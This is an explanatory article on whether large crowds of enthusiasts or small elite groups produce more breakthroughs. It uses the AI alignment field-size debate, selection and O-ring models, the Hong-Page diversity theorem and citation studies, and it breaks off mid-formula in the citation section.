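# Many enthusiasts or a few elite researchers: which is more likely to produce a scientific or engineering breakthrough

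## What the question asks

People who study science have long asked whether breakthroughs in science and engineering come mainly from a few exceptional people or from the combined work of many. Anyone with a hard technical problem and a budget faces a practical version of this question. A government that wants a vaccine, or a charity that funds research on a neglected disease, can back a small group of the best people it can find or try to draw in as many willing people as possible. Economists, sociologists and historians have gathered a good deal of evidence on the choice, though most of it bears on only part of the question.

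The dispute is especially lively in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is about alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### The argument in AI safety

In September 2022, Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace addressed this question on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, in response to researchers who had lost hope of solving AI alignment. By their count, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. They argued that almost every significant breakthrough comes after thousands or tens of thousands of scientists have worked on the problem for decades. In their view, slow progress was therefore to be expected from a field of 150 and didn't mean the problem was insoluble. They wanted tens of thousands of people to work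 on it for several decades.

Woods and Ace gave no source for that ratio, and it depends heavily on whom one counts. The scientists "working on" a discovery might be the few dozen who studied the same phenomenon or everyone in the discipline. They also made an exception for the early Enlightenment, when a handful of scientists found a great deal because easy discoveries remained. That exception weakens their argument, since a field barely ten years old might also have easy discoveries left.

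Their other argument was that researchers who feel a solution is decades away may be wrong. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane that flew. This is a reason not to despair, but it does little to support having many people work on a problem, because the Wrights were only two people, brothers who ran a bicycle business.

A commenter on the post rejected the premise, arguing that a company with a difficult technical problem usually assigns its very best people and supports them well, rather than sending 10,000 people to work on it. The commenter said a group of twenty often does far better than an effort with thousands. One example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that would supposedly have done worse with 10,000 employees. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. One bad example does not refute the general point, but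 it suggests that a small group's success can be hard to judge while it is still going on.

Defenders of the post replied that more people would at least try more things. They argued that the field had few research agendas (worked-out programmes for attacking the problem), and that each new one would raise the odds that somebody had the right one. The commenter, however, saw many new groups but almost no new agendas. By the commenter's reckoning, nearly all the agendas in a recent list were at least five years old, and most newcomers worked on near-term problems in the hope of learning something about the long-term one.

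That reckoning is one person's judgement, and it depends on how much an old agenda has to change before it counts as new. The defenders also had other explanations for it, none of which requires that size itself does harm. Perhaps the field's norms of modesty taught newcomers to defer to their elders, or the first people to enter a field are unusually able. Joining an agenda is also easier than inventing one, and the pioneers had none to join.

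To avoid crowding, the defenders imagined the 10,000 people spread across hundreds of organisations, with some working alone, so that each researcher would deal with no more colleagues than usual. They said that a large company may well innovate less than a small one, but that it would be strange if having more small companies led to less innovation.

The commenter doubted the comparison with startups because most people who enter alignment need structure and guidance, so the hundreds of organisations would all draw on the same few experienced researchers. The commenter added that many of the people most likely to make progress were already busy with newcomers, and that leading researchers often complained in interviews that their surroundings had become worse for thinking. Splitting a field into more organisations does not raise its mentor capacity, the number of newcomers that experienced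 researchers can supervise well.

Startups also have money as a rough measure of success. Thousands of founders can pursue it without anyone directing them, because those who fail to make money eventually go out of business. Alignment had no such measure. Many entrants seemed to the commenter to be confused about what the problem was, and some did ordinary work on AI capabilities and called it alignment. A crowd of 10,000 would settle on a proxy that was easy to score but only loosely tied to progress. The commenter's example was cognitive psychology, where researchers had chased p-values, the statistic that often decided whether a result was publishable. The commenter thought the whole field had produced less useful insight than Daniel Kahneman alone in his active years. The warning about proxies is serious, but the comparison with Kahneman is weaker because it sets a Nobel laureate, picked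 in hindsight, against the average of the field in which he trained and had his ideas tested.

The commenter's last objection was that large groups become cautious and conformist, because they have to coordinate and because one member can damage a group more easily than another can create value for it. The commenter cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments converged on much the same policies even though far more countries and researchers could have tried something unusual than in any earlier pandemic. But this example is about regulators, whereas the dispute is about scientific innovation, which the commenter granted was probably greater than in earlier pandemics.

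Habryka, project lead of the discussion site LessWrong, has made a similar case about effective altruism as a whole. Larger communities that try to act together need more conformity to function, which Habryka counts as "one of the strongest arguments against growth".

The two sides ended closer together than their opening statements suggest. The commenter accepted that a research field could take a form that scales much better than the present one. The defenders agreed and admitted that the field could not yet make good use of 10,000 people, though they thought it would be very surprising if 150 were the best number. The field has grown since. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) estimates how much work alignment has received and compares its progress with that of other problems after similar amounts of effort. It dates much of the progress in alignment to the last four or five years,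 as the field expanded.

### Number, selection and organisation

The twenty excellent people in a company are not only fewer than the thousands in a sprawling programme. They were also chosen with care, and they probably work in one place under a leader who knows what each of them is doing. If they do better, any of these differences could be the reason. Much of the debate treats these differences as one, so it helps to separate the number of people, how they were chosen and how their work is organised.

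- **Number** is how many people work on the problem.
- **Selection** is how well the people who recruit them pick out those who will do good work.
- **Organisation** is how they divide into teams, who sets their direction, who trains the newcomers and how anybody judges the results.

The *talent pool* is everyone who works on a problem or could be drawn into working on it, whether or not they work together. An *elite group* is a small number of researchers selected for exceptional ability or an exceptional record. An *enthusiast* works on a problem by choice and has not passed such a selection, but may be as able as anyone in the elite group.

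Attracting many enthusiasts and selecting an elite few can work together. Suppose a funder wants twenty researchers. If 200 people are interested in the problem, the best twenty are the top tenth of the pool. If 20,000 are interested, they are the top thousandth, and very likely a stronger group. So even a funder who believes only in elites has a reason to want a large talent pool. But the benefit depends on how well the funder can identify the best twenty. This is usually measured by *selection accuracy*, the correlation between the signal used to choose people and how well they later perform. If it is near zero, the twenty chosen are close to a random sample, and the 19,980 people turned away are on average about as good.

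Growth can also make selection harder. In a memo on the expansion of effective altruism, Habryka argued that once a movement has money and standing, it attracts people who mainly want a share of them and who are hard to tell from people who believe in its aims. Habryka informally asked acquaintances in competitive academic fields how much of their laboratories' lunch conversation was about impressing grant and tenure committees. Their answers ranged from a quarter to three quarters, with a median of about half. The poll illustrates how a signal that once identified good researchers loses its value when enough people learn to produce it on purpose.

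Woods and Ace recognized that researchers differ in quality, and said the field lacked "quality-adjusted researcher-years". But adjusting for quality assumes that some number of middling researchers add up to one excellent one. That is plausible for routine work. The case for elites is, in effect, that no such number exists for the hardest problems, because no number of people who would each miss the key idea can replace one person who would see it.

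*Team size* is the number of people who jointly produce one piece of work, while *field size* is the number of people or papers in a whole research area. A thousand researchers could form one laboratory or two hundred teams of five, and the field would be the same size either way. Companies that put a few excellent people on a hard problem are evidence about teams, so the commenter's best example does not support the conclusion about the field. The defenders observed that cities innovate more than small towns, and that a larger world population has meant more people trying things. But those people were free to work on whatever proved fruitful, so cities are weak evidence about the commenter's worry, which was about directing a large number of people at one particular problem.

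### Finding a principle and building on it

The number of people a breakthrough needs also depends on the kind of problem. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting. These four people did most of the work of identifying nuclear fission, though they drew on years of research by others. Turning it into a weapon took the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people. Hahn and Strassmann were investigating something nobody understood, whereas the later engineers knew the principle and could break the remaining work into tasks.

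*Big science* is research done through large organisations with large budgets, shared equipment and divided labour. One example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva on which thousands of physicists depend. Dividing labour works best when people can describe the tasks before assigning them. Habryka's memo includes a similar idea about startups, which Habryka believed came from the investor Marc Andreessen. Before a company has a product that customers want, a small team works from a tentative vision that outsiders find hard to follow. Once the company has such a product, it should hire quickly. Habryka was unsure how far this applies to a research community, and startups have the advantage that customers let them know when they have reached the second stage.

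AI safety researchers disagree about whether their field needs a breakthrough or many small improvements. Some think alignment has a hard central problem that someone must solve before much other work is worth doing. Others point to medicine and computer chess, where many small improvements added up, and see no reason why safety should be different. The usual reply is that these fields had already solved their central problems, so only small improvements were left. People's views on this tend to determine how useful they think 10,000 more researchers would be.

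The answer also depends on whether the best or the worst contributions determine the overall result. In a *strong-link problem*, the best ones do. For example, one correct proof settles a mathematical conjecture, however many other attempts fail. Food safety is a *weak-link problem*, where the result depends on the worst contributions, because one contaminated ingredient can poison the whole meal even if the others are excellent. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that science as a whole is a strong-link problem.

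Both sides can use that idea. If only the best contribution counts, a funder should want the most brilliant people available, but also many attempts, because the best of a thousand tries will usually beat the best of ten. The argument for many attempts holds only if failures do little harm. In complaining about mentors' time, proxies and conformity, the commenter is in effect arguing that failures in alignment do a lot of harm. Someone also has to notice a good proof, and finding it takes more reading as the field produces more papers.

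### What different kinds of evidence can test

No single kind of evidence bears on all of these claims. A simple model can show how the number of researchers trades off against how selectively they are chosen, but not whether its assumptions hold in a real laboratory. Citation records show whose work the important papers draw on, though not whether those papers would have appeared without the lesser work around them. Studies of team and field size bear most directly on the claims about organisation and conformity, but researchers choose their teams to suit their problems, which makes cause and effect hard to establish. A *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes who does research for reasons unrelated to the research, gives better evidence of cause and effect. Such events are rare and often violent. Open contests test enthusiasts directly, but almost always on problems that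 already have a clear score, which alignment was said to lack. Historical cases such as the Manhattan Project can prove that a way of working is possible. They are a poor guide to how often it succeeds, because historians write far more about the projects that worked.

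## What simple models predict

The simplest way to compare many enthusiasts with a few elite researchers is to give each person a single number for ability and assume that everyone works alone and the most able person makes the breakthrough. The comparison then depends only on how able the best member of each group is likely to be.

### The best of 10,000 and the best of 20

Suppose ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits adult height. About one person in six is then more than one standard deviation above average, and one in a thousand is more than 3.1 above. A funder who recruits 10,000 people at random can expect the most able of them to be about 3.85 standard deviations above average. A second funder tests 20,000 people and hires the top twenty, or 0.1%. If the test measures ability perfectly, this funder can expect a slightly better best researcher, at about 4.0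 standard deviations above average, with one five-hundredth of the payroll.

But no test of research ability is perfect. If selection accuracy is 0.5, a candidate's ability is on average half as far above the mean as their score. The twenty people hired have an average score of about 3.4, so their average ability is about 1.7. The best of them can be expected to exceed that average by about 1.6, for an ability of about 3.3, well below the best of the 10,000. The two funders' best researchers have the same expected ability when selection accuracy is near 0.77, where the test accounts for about 60% of the variation in ability. If accuracy is zero, the best of the twenty has an expected ability of only 1.9.

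At a test accuracy of 0.5, the crowd's best member is better than the elite's, but the crowd needs far more people. Even with this mediocre test, the best of twenty selected people is expected to be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is about as good as the best of 1,300 random recruits. The returns to size also shrink. The expected best is about 2.5 among 100 random people, 3.2 among 1,000, 3.85 among 10,000 and 4.4 among 100,000. A funder who can pay for only a few hundred people should therefore select them, even with a test of accuracy 0.5.

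The number of people matters more if the distribution has a heavier tail than the bell curve, meaning that extreme results are less rare. If doubling the output makes a result four times rarer, for example, then having a hundred times as many people raises the expected best output tenfold. Under the bell curve, going from 100 people to 10,000 raises the expected best only from 2.5 to 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. But a heavy tail also makes it more valuable to find the right person in advance. A good test will do this if extreme results come from ability that shows up early. If they come from luck, or from an odd combination of interests that no test measures, selection accuracy is low and the funder can only buy more attempts.

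The calculation assumes that someone will recognise the best result, which is easier with a flying machine than with a theory. *The more the merrier?*, a study of decisions by groups whose members don't confer, concluded that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems of "low demonstrability", where a person with the right answer can't easily show the others that it is right. A crowd of 10,000 might therefore fail to act on a solution that one of its members has found.

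It also leaves out any benefit from building on other people's work. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare groups whose members worked separately, with the best answer chosen afterwards, with chains in which each person started from the previous person's answer. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and on how much freedom each person had to change the solution.

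Finally, enthusiasts chose the problem themselves, so they are not a random sample and may be better suited to it than most people. If so, the figure for the crowd is too low, but a funder can't use the model to estimate by how much.

### Strong links and gatekeeping

Counting only the best result treats research as a strong-link problem. Mastroianni defends this view on the blog Experimental History, arguing mostly from the history of science that bad work hardly matters in the long run. Phlogiston, the luminiferous ether and the earth-centred universe all had followers, but theories that explained the world better replaced them, though this sometimes took longer than a lifetime.

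Mastroianni concludes that peer review and grant panels suit weak-link problems because they try to keep out the worst work. Reviewers are also less likely to approve novel, risky or interdisciplinary projects, so in a strong-link problem they may stop the few projects that matter. Mastroianni quotes several Nobel laureates who doubted that they or their colleagues could have had the same careers today. Peter Higgs, who won the physics prize in 2013, thought no university would now consider him productive enough to hire. Sydney Brenner said much the same of Frederick Sanger, who won two chemistry prizes but published little of importance between 1952 and 1967.

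These recollections come from people who got through. They make it plausible that a strict filter can turn away a future laureate, but they can't show how often that happens or how many poor projects a looser filter would have funded.

Mastroianni also describes winning at the Olympics as a strong-link problem, since only a country's best athletes matter, yet countries select their Olympic teams very strictly. They can do so because a stopwatch accurately measures a runner's speed. A strong-link problem is therefore a reason to let many people try, but only if selectors can't tell in advance who will be best.

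Peer review measures the quality of research much less accurately than a stopwatch measures time. Esarey (2017), in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?*, simulated several systems of journal review and found that chance played a large part in all of them. In each system, the average reader would have judged most of the accepted papers to be below the journal's standard. These results depend on Esarey's assumptions about how much reviewers disagree, but they suggest that an expert panel's accuracy can be well below 0.77.

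Max Tabarrok turned Mastroianni's argument into a small model of quality control. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced it in *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023). In the model, projects vary in quality, with most near the middle, and peer review removes exactly the worse half. If impact rises in proportion to quality, review raises average impact a good deal. If nearly all the impact comes from the few best projects, Tabarrok argued, average impact barely changes, and reviewing may not be worth the effort.

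Rejecting the worst projects can raise average impact without changing the total. Imagine 100 projects, two of which produce all the impact. Rejecting the worst fifty keeps both winners and doubles the average. If the funder can then spend the savings on fifty more projects as good as those that remain, it can expect about two more winners. So even in a strong-link problem, weeding out the worst projects is useful when places are scarce, as they are for grants. It is less useful when places are nearly unlimited, as they are for papers posted online. This reasoning assumes that the filter never rejects the best work, and Tabarrok pointed out that this makes peer review look more reliable than it is.

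Several readers of Experimental History objected that bad work can do great harm. Their main example was Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, which damaged public health long after other scientists had refuted it. One reply was that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while ensuring that people believe the right things is a separate, weak-link problem. The distinction helps, but scientists use the same journals for both. The objection is stronger in fields where people act on a result before others have checked it.

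Another reader noted that poor work also takes up the time of whoever has to sort through it. Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia (2015), in *Above a Swamp*, modelled scientists for whom checking other people's work takes effort, and some low-quality research survived in every equilibrium. A third reader, who used research papers at work, thought much of science answers small practical questions for which average quality matters. That seems right, though it is less of a problem for Mastroianni's argument when the aim is a breakthrough.

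### When every step has to work

An engineering breakthrough often needs many things to go right at once. The economist Michael Kremer modeled such work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named the model after the O-rings in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold weather made that one kind malfunction.

In Kremer's model, a product requires *n* tasks, with one worker on each in the simplest case. A worker's skill, *q*, is the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. If any mistake makes the product worthless, *q* is the probability of doing the task correctly. Mistakes are independent, so the expected value of the product is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ. If ten people each do their task correctly 99% of the time, the product succeeds about 90% of the time. If each does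 it correctly 90% of the time, the product succeeds only about 35% of the time, so small differences in skill between people can produce large differences between teams.

Kremer assumed that quantity can't replace quality within a single chain of tasks, just as two mediocre quarterbacks don't make one good one. In his model, skilled people also contribute most when they work with other skilled people. Replacing a 90% worker with a 99% worker raises a ten-person team's success rate by about 8 percentage points if the other nine are at 99%, but by only 3.5 if they are at 90%.

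This gives a reason to concentrate talent. Suppose ten stronger and ten weaker workers are split into two teams of ten. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 94% if all the stronger workers are on one team, compared with about 81% if each team gets five of each kind.

Large numbers can still help, because a funder can pay for several teams. Six separate teams of ten, with every member at 90%, have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, slightly better than one team of ten with every member at 99%. But this soon becomes expensive as the chain gets longer. With fifty steps, a team whose members are at 99% succeeds about 60% of the time, while a team whose members are at 90% succeeds about once in 200 attempts. It would take about 180 of the weaker teams, or 9,000 people, to match one team of fifty at 99%.

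A problem can be weak-link inside each team and strong-link across teams. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines the two in a similar way for the economies of whole countries. In its model, a failure anywhere in a production chain lowers output, while the most productive industries contribute out of proportion to their number.

The O-ring model fits research less well when people can repair mistakes, as when a mathematician finds a gap in a proof and fills it. It fits better when nobody can retry a failed step, as in a rocket launch. Kremer considered a version in which workers catch mistakes between stages and stop spending effort on defective items. The most capable people then belong at the later stages, where a mistake would waste the most earlier work. Kremer's example was Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and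 Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A few outstanding people can then make use of many ordinary ones, as long as somebody checks the work between stages.

### The cost of talking to one another

Neither the best-of-N model nor the O-ring model accounts for the effort of communication. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought this effort was decisive in software. Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

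If every member of a group of *n* people must keep in touch with every other member, the group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels of communication. A group of 20 has 190 channels. A group of 10,000 has 500 times as many people but 49,995,000 channels, about 263,000 times as many.

No organisation of 10,000 people works like that. If the same people form 500 teams of twenty, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of channels falls to about 220,000, less than half of one percent of the original figure. The defenders of Woods and Ace's post imagined a similar structure, with hundreds of separate organisations. Such a structure reduces the coordination needed only if the work divides along the same lines as the teams. If one team needs to know what another has just learned, the two still have to coordinate, even though the lower channel count leaves this out.

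Brooks recognized that a small elite team can be the most efficient way to do a large job and still be too slow. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined giving the work to ten people, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, with another sevenfold gain because so few people had to communicate. They would still have needed ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete.

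### Diverse groups against groups of the ablest

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, asked whether an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants should hire the twenty highest scorers or twenty at random, a question the other models don't cover. Both groups are the same size, so only selection differs. Hong and Page described conditions under which the random twenty do better, because the highest scorers tend to approach the problem in the same way and get stuck in the same places.

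Their simulation used a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, had a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value. Over fifty trials, the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56 and ten random agents reached 94.53. With twenty agents in each group, the gap was about half as large, with the best agents averaging 93.78 and the random agents 94.72.

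The agents hardly differed in ability, however. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3, so choosing agents at random added variety with very little loss of ability. People who think that only a few researchers could solve a hard problem have much larger differences in mind.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on a short list of assumptions:

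- An agent never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing by repeating its own search.
- No agent always finds the best solution.
- For every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool can move on from it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

The proof is fairly simple. The whole pool working together can get stuck only at the best solution, because at any other solution at least one agent can find a better one. The best agent working alone sometimes gets stuck at a worse solution, and so does any number of identical copies of it. A large enough group drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will contain every kind of agent. A group of only the best agents from a far larger draw will consist entirely of copies of the single best agent, so the random group does better.

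The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found that the theorem was false as stated, because two solutions might have the same value and an agent could move between them without improving anything. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this, but Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. With six kinds of agent, for example, it compares fifty agents picked at random, who almost certainly include all six kinds, with fifty copies of the best one, which is not a choice any employer faces.

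Hong and Page had acknowledged that the agents were identical because of the simplified version they presented, and said that the best agents in their general version would be similar but not identical. In a reply to Thompson, which appears at the end of The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page treated the missing assumption as a technicality, since two randomly chosen values have zero probability of being exactly equal. Page added that the extreme result was meant to show whether a random group could ever beat a group of the best, and that ability can trump diversity under other conditions. This position is more modest than the one in Page's 2007 book, where Page compared the truth of the claim to that of 1 + 1 = 2. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson also reads the result modestly, as a proof that choosing the best individuals isn't automatically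 right.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds value in her discussion of randomness. Romaniega (2023) sides with Thompson in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Romaniega counts ten assumptions behind the theorem, including an unlimited supply of copies of each agent, and shows that together they guarantee that the random group unanimously reaches the right answer. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, including no copies, a similar theorem favours ability.

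For hard research problems, the theorem's least plausible assumption is probably that someone in the pool can always make progress. This excludes the situation that the case for elite groups depends on, in which nobody in a large crowd would see the next step. The theorem also assumes that no single person could always solve the problem alone.

The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and other researchers have reproduced its result. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* that groups of nine random agents beat the nine best agents in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Thompson also reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which is known to help search algorithms, rather than diversity, because groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group.

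Grim and colleagues found the reverse, that maximally diverse groups beat random ones. The disagreement seems to come from the definition of diversity. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built their groups to repeat as few step lengths as possible. On their account, having more distinct methods helps a group. Daniel Singer, a co-author of that study, also defends the diversity reading in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and argues that the dispute shows a need to be clearer about how to measure diversity.

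Grim and colleagues then tested whether the best agents' scores reflected ability. When each point has a random value, an agent's score on one circle has a correlation of only about 0.16 with its score on another. This correlation measures selection accuracy, and at 0.16 the "best" agents are mostly lucky. When the researchers smoothed the values, so that good solutions tended to lie near other good ones, the correlation rose to 0.89 with slight smoothing and about 0.98 with more. Past a certain smoothness, groups of the best agents won by a small margin.

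Accuracy explained only part of the result, because random groups still won at some levels of smoothness where the correlation was already above 0.95. They also regained their lead when agents could use a wider range of step lengths. When all the agents searched at once and the group continued from the best point any of them had found, mixed groups did better than either kind alone. Groups of nine that included three or four of the best agents did particularly well.

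*Ability and Diversity of Skills*, by William Geller and Michał Misiurewicz, presents a model without clones. There are twenty possible skills, and a problem is easier if more of them are useful for it. In one example, two teams have two people each. Both members of the abler team have the same two skills, and each skill works half the time. The members of the diverse team have four different skills between them, and each works only 40% of the time. Diversity matters more on hard problems in this example. If just one of the twenty skills is useful, the diverse team has an 8% chance of making progress and the abler team 7.5%. If all twenty are useful, the abler team has a 94% chance and the diverse team 87%.

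Studies of real groups don't clearly agree. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research in which individual ability tended to matter more on difficult technical and mathematical problems, while diversity mattered more for estimating quantities. These findings may be compatible, since a problem can be hard either because few methods work on it or because the one that works takes great skill to apply.

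This work gives funders a reason to draw on a wide talent pool and avoid hiring 20 people with the same training. It offers little guidance on whether to hire 20 people or 10,000, because Hong and Page compared groups of equal size.

### Where each model favours numbers or selection

The figures in the first row apply to the comparison between 10,000 random people and twenty chosen from 20,000.

| Model | Conditions that favour numbers or a wider mix | Conditions that favour selection |
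|---|---|---|
| Best of N | Selection accuracy is below about 0.77, or extreme results come from causes that no test detects, and people can recognise the best result | Selection accuracy is above about 0.77, or the budget covers only a few hundred people |
| Mastroianni's strong-link argument | Reviewers tend to reject unusual work, and failures are cheap and harmless | A test identifies the best in advance, or bad work does harm and takes long to sort through |
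| Kremer's O-ring model | The chain of steps is short or people can repair mistakes, and many teams can try | The chain is long and one mistake ruins the result |
| Brooks's law | The work divides into parts that need little contact, and the job is too big for a small team to finish in time | Everyone needs to know what the others are doing, or newcomers depend on a few busy experts |
| Hong and Page's model, with groups of equal size | The highest scorers share the same methods, and many other useful methods exist | Scores on one problem predict scores on the next, and few useful methods exist |

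## Whose work the important papers build on

How much selection matters depends on how unequal scientists' contributions are. In simple models the degree of inequality is an assumption, but citation records offer some evidence about it, because scientists list the earlier work they used. Since about 1970 sociologists have used these lists to study whether important papers build on the work of a few outstanding people or many ordinary ones.

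The *Newton hypothesis* is the claim that science advances mainly through a small number of outstanding scientists. Its name refers to Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The opposing *Ortega hypothesis* holds that major advances rest on the modest work of many ordinary scientists. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science had progressed largely thanks to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre".

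The sociologist Jonathan Cole contrasted the two views in *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970) and named the one he rejected after Ortega. Ortega might well have rejected it too, since Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found no distinction between elite and ordinary scientists in his book. Ortega placed all modern scientists among the masses because he thought each knew little outside one narrow specialty.

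### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². If 10,000 people in a field have published exactly one paper, Lotka's law predicts 2,500 with two, about 1,100 with three, 100 with ten and one with a hundred. Assuming nobody has published more than a hundred, the field has about 16,350 authors. About 61% of them have a single paper, and together they wrote 19% of the papers. Half the papers come from the roughly 1,230 authors who have written at least eight.

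The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a steeper rule in 1963. Price's law holds that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. In the field of 16,350, the top 128 people would write half the papers under Price's law, but only about 16% under Lotka's. Price's law also implies that a field adds few leading scientists as it grows. When a field expands from 100 authors to 10,000, the group that writes half the papers grows only from ten to 100.

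Later data mostly contradict Price's law and fit Lotka's better. The science blog Nintil cites a count by John Ioannidis and colleagues of the roughly 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Price meant his law for single fields, but if it held for all of them together, fewer than 4,000 people would have written half the papers. In fact, the 150,000 scientists who published every year accounted for about 40%.

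The same 150,000 people, 1% of the total, co-wrote 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Long author lists may explain part of that figure, since they are more likely to include at least one of these people. Even so, very influential papers seem to come from a narrower group than papers in general.

### The case for fewer physicists

For *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up the people it cited, according to Nintil. Nine leading departments employed 21% of physicists but received 60% of the citations. Physicists with at least one honorific award made up 26% of the profession and received 70%. The most heavily cited physicists, about 8% of all physicists, received 43%. Papers of little influence also drew mostly on the work of eminent physicists.

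The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. They pointed out that 80% of the articles *Physical Review* published in 1963 were cited four times or fewer in the 1966 citation index, and 47% were cited once or not at all. In *Shoddy research*, the science writer Bernard Dixon (1972) wrote in *The Spectator* that many such papers had no readers except their authors. The figures don't show that, because the 1966 index covers only one year of citations.

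The Coles recognised that 15–20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite. They argued that the scientists who did this work had many "functional equivalents", other people who could have done it. Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist, would be much harder to replace than someone he had cited once.

This is plausible, but a funder can't use it to decide whom to drop. Suppose three leading researchers each use ten papers, and the thirty papers come from thirty different people among a hundred ordinary colleagues. The other seventy contributed nothing to the leaders' work, but nobody could have named them beforehand. If a funder drops seventy of the hundred at random, it can expect to lose 21 of the thirty useful papers, unless the people who remain write them instead.

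The Coles thought that university departments could recognise promising applicants. They were less sure that the brightest would still apply to a shrinking profession.

Stephen Cole later found evidence against the 1972 inference. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) studied the assistant professors whom American physics departments hired between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. If the extra recruits had been weaker, the proportion of new hires who published work that other physicists cited should have fallen as hiring rose. That proportion stayed roughly constant, so Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter the field.

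One citation within three years was enough to count as a contribution, so the result is weak evidence about future scientists of Gell-Mann's calibre. It still gives some reason to doubt that departments pick the best candidates. When posts became scarce, departments could be more selective, yet their recruits were no more likely to be cited even once within three years. Either departments selected poorly or, as the Coles had feared, able people had begun to go elsewhere.

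### A larger test

*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) tested the two hypotheses on about 868,000 papers from 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, along with the papers they cited going back to 1996. It sorted the papers by citations into six classes: the top 1%, the next 4%, 5%, 15% and 25%, and the bottom half.

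The researchers reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis is right, top and ordinary papers should cite medium-impact work equally often. If the Newton hypothesis is right, top papers should cite earlier top papers more often than ordinary papers do. The data fit the Newton hypothesis in all four fields. By Nintil's reading, more than half the references in top life sciences papers were to other papers in the top 1%.

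The differences were much smaller in the physical sciences and especially in the social sciences. Bornmann and colleagues suggested that social scientists belong to separate schools of thought that share fewer landmark papers. Their database was also limited, covering only 3% of the references in the social sciences, compared with 43% in the life sciences.

Bornmann and colleagues tested whether scientists simply cite whatever is already popular by repeating the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Scientists publishing in 2003 had mostly finished writing before anyone could know how many citations a 2002 paper would receive. The pattern hardly changed, so it is unlikely that they were just following citation counts. However, they could still see who had written a new paper and may have favoured famous colleagues.

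Bornmann and colleagues thought their findings might justify concentrating money on scientists with top papers, particularly in the life and health sciences. But they classified papers rather than scientists, and a top paper can come from someone who never writes another. A large, busy specialty could also produce the same pattern, because its papers tend to be highly cited and to cite other highly cited papers.

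Top papers also cited a good deal of medium-impact work. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. That work may have been indispensable, as a minor component can be in Kremer's O-ring model.

More recent studies also find that a few works account for much of the influence. In *See further upon the giants*, Jo, Liu and Wang (2022) developed a way to identify each paper's "giant", the reference it builds on most. About 95% of papers had a giant, and relatively few works served as one.

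Liu, Kunal and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science*, found a complication in a set of more than 30 million papers. Influential papers tend to cite works that eventually become famous, but they cite them while those works are still obscure. The researchers measured this with a quantity they called capacity:

φ = 1 − *c*\*/*c*∞

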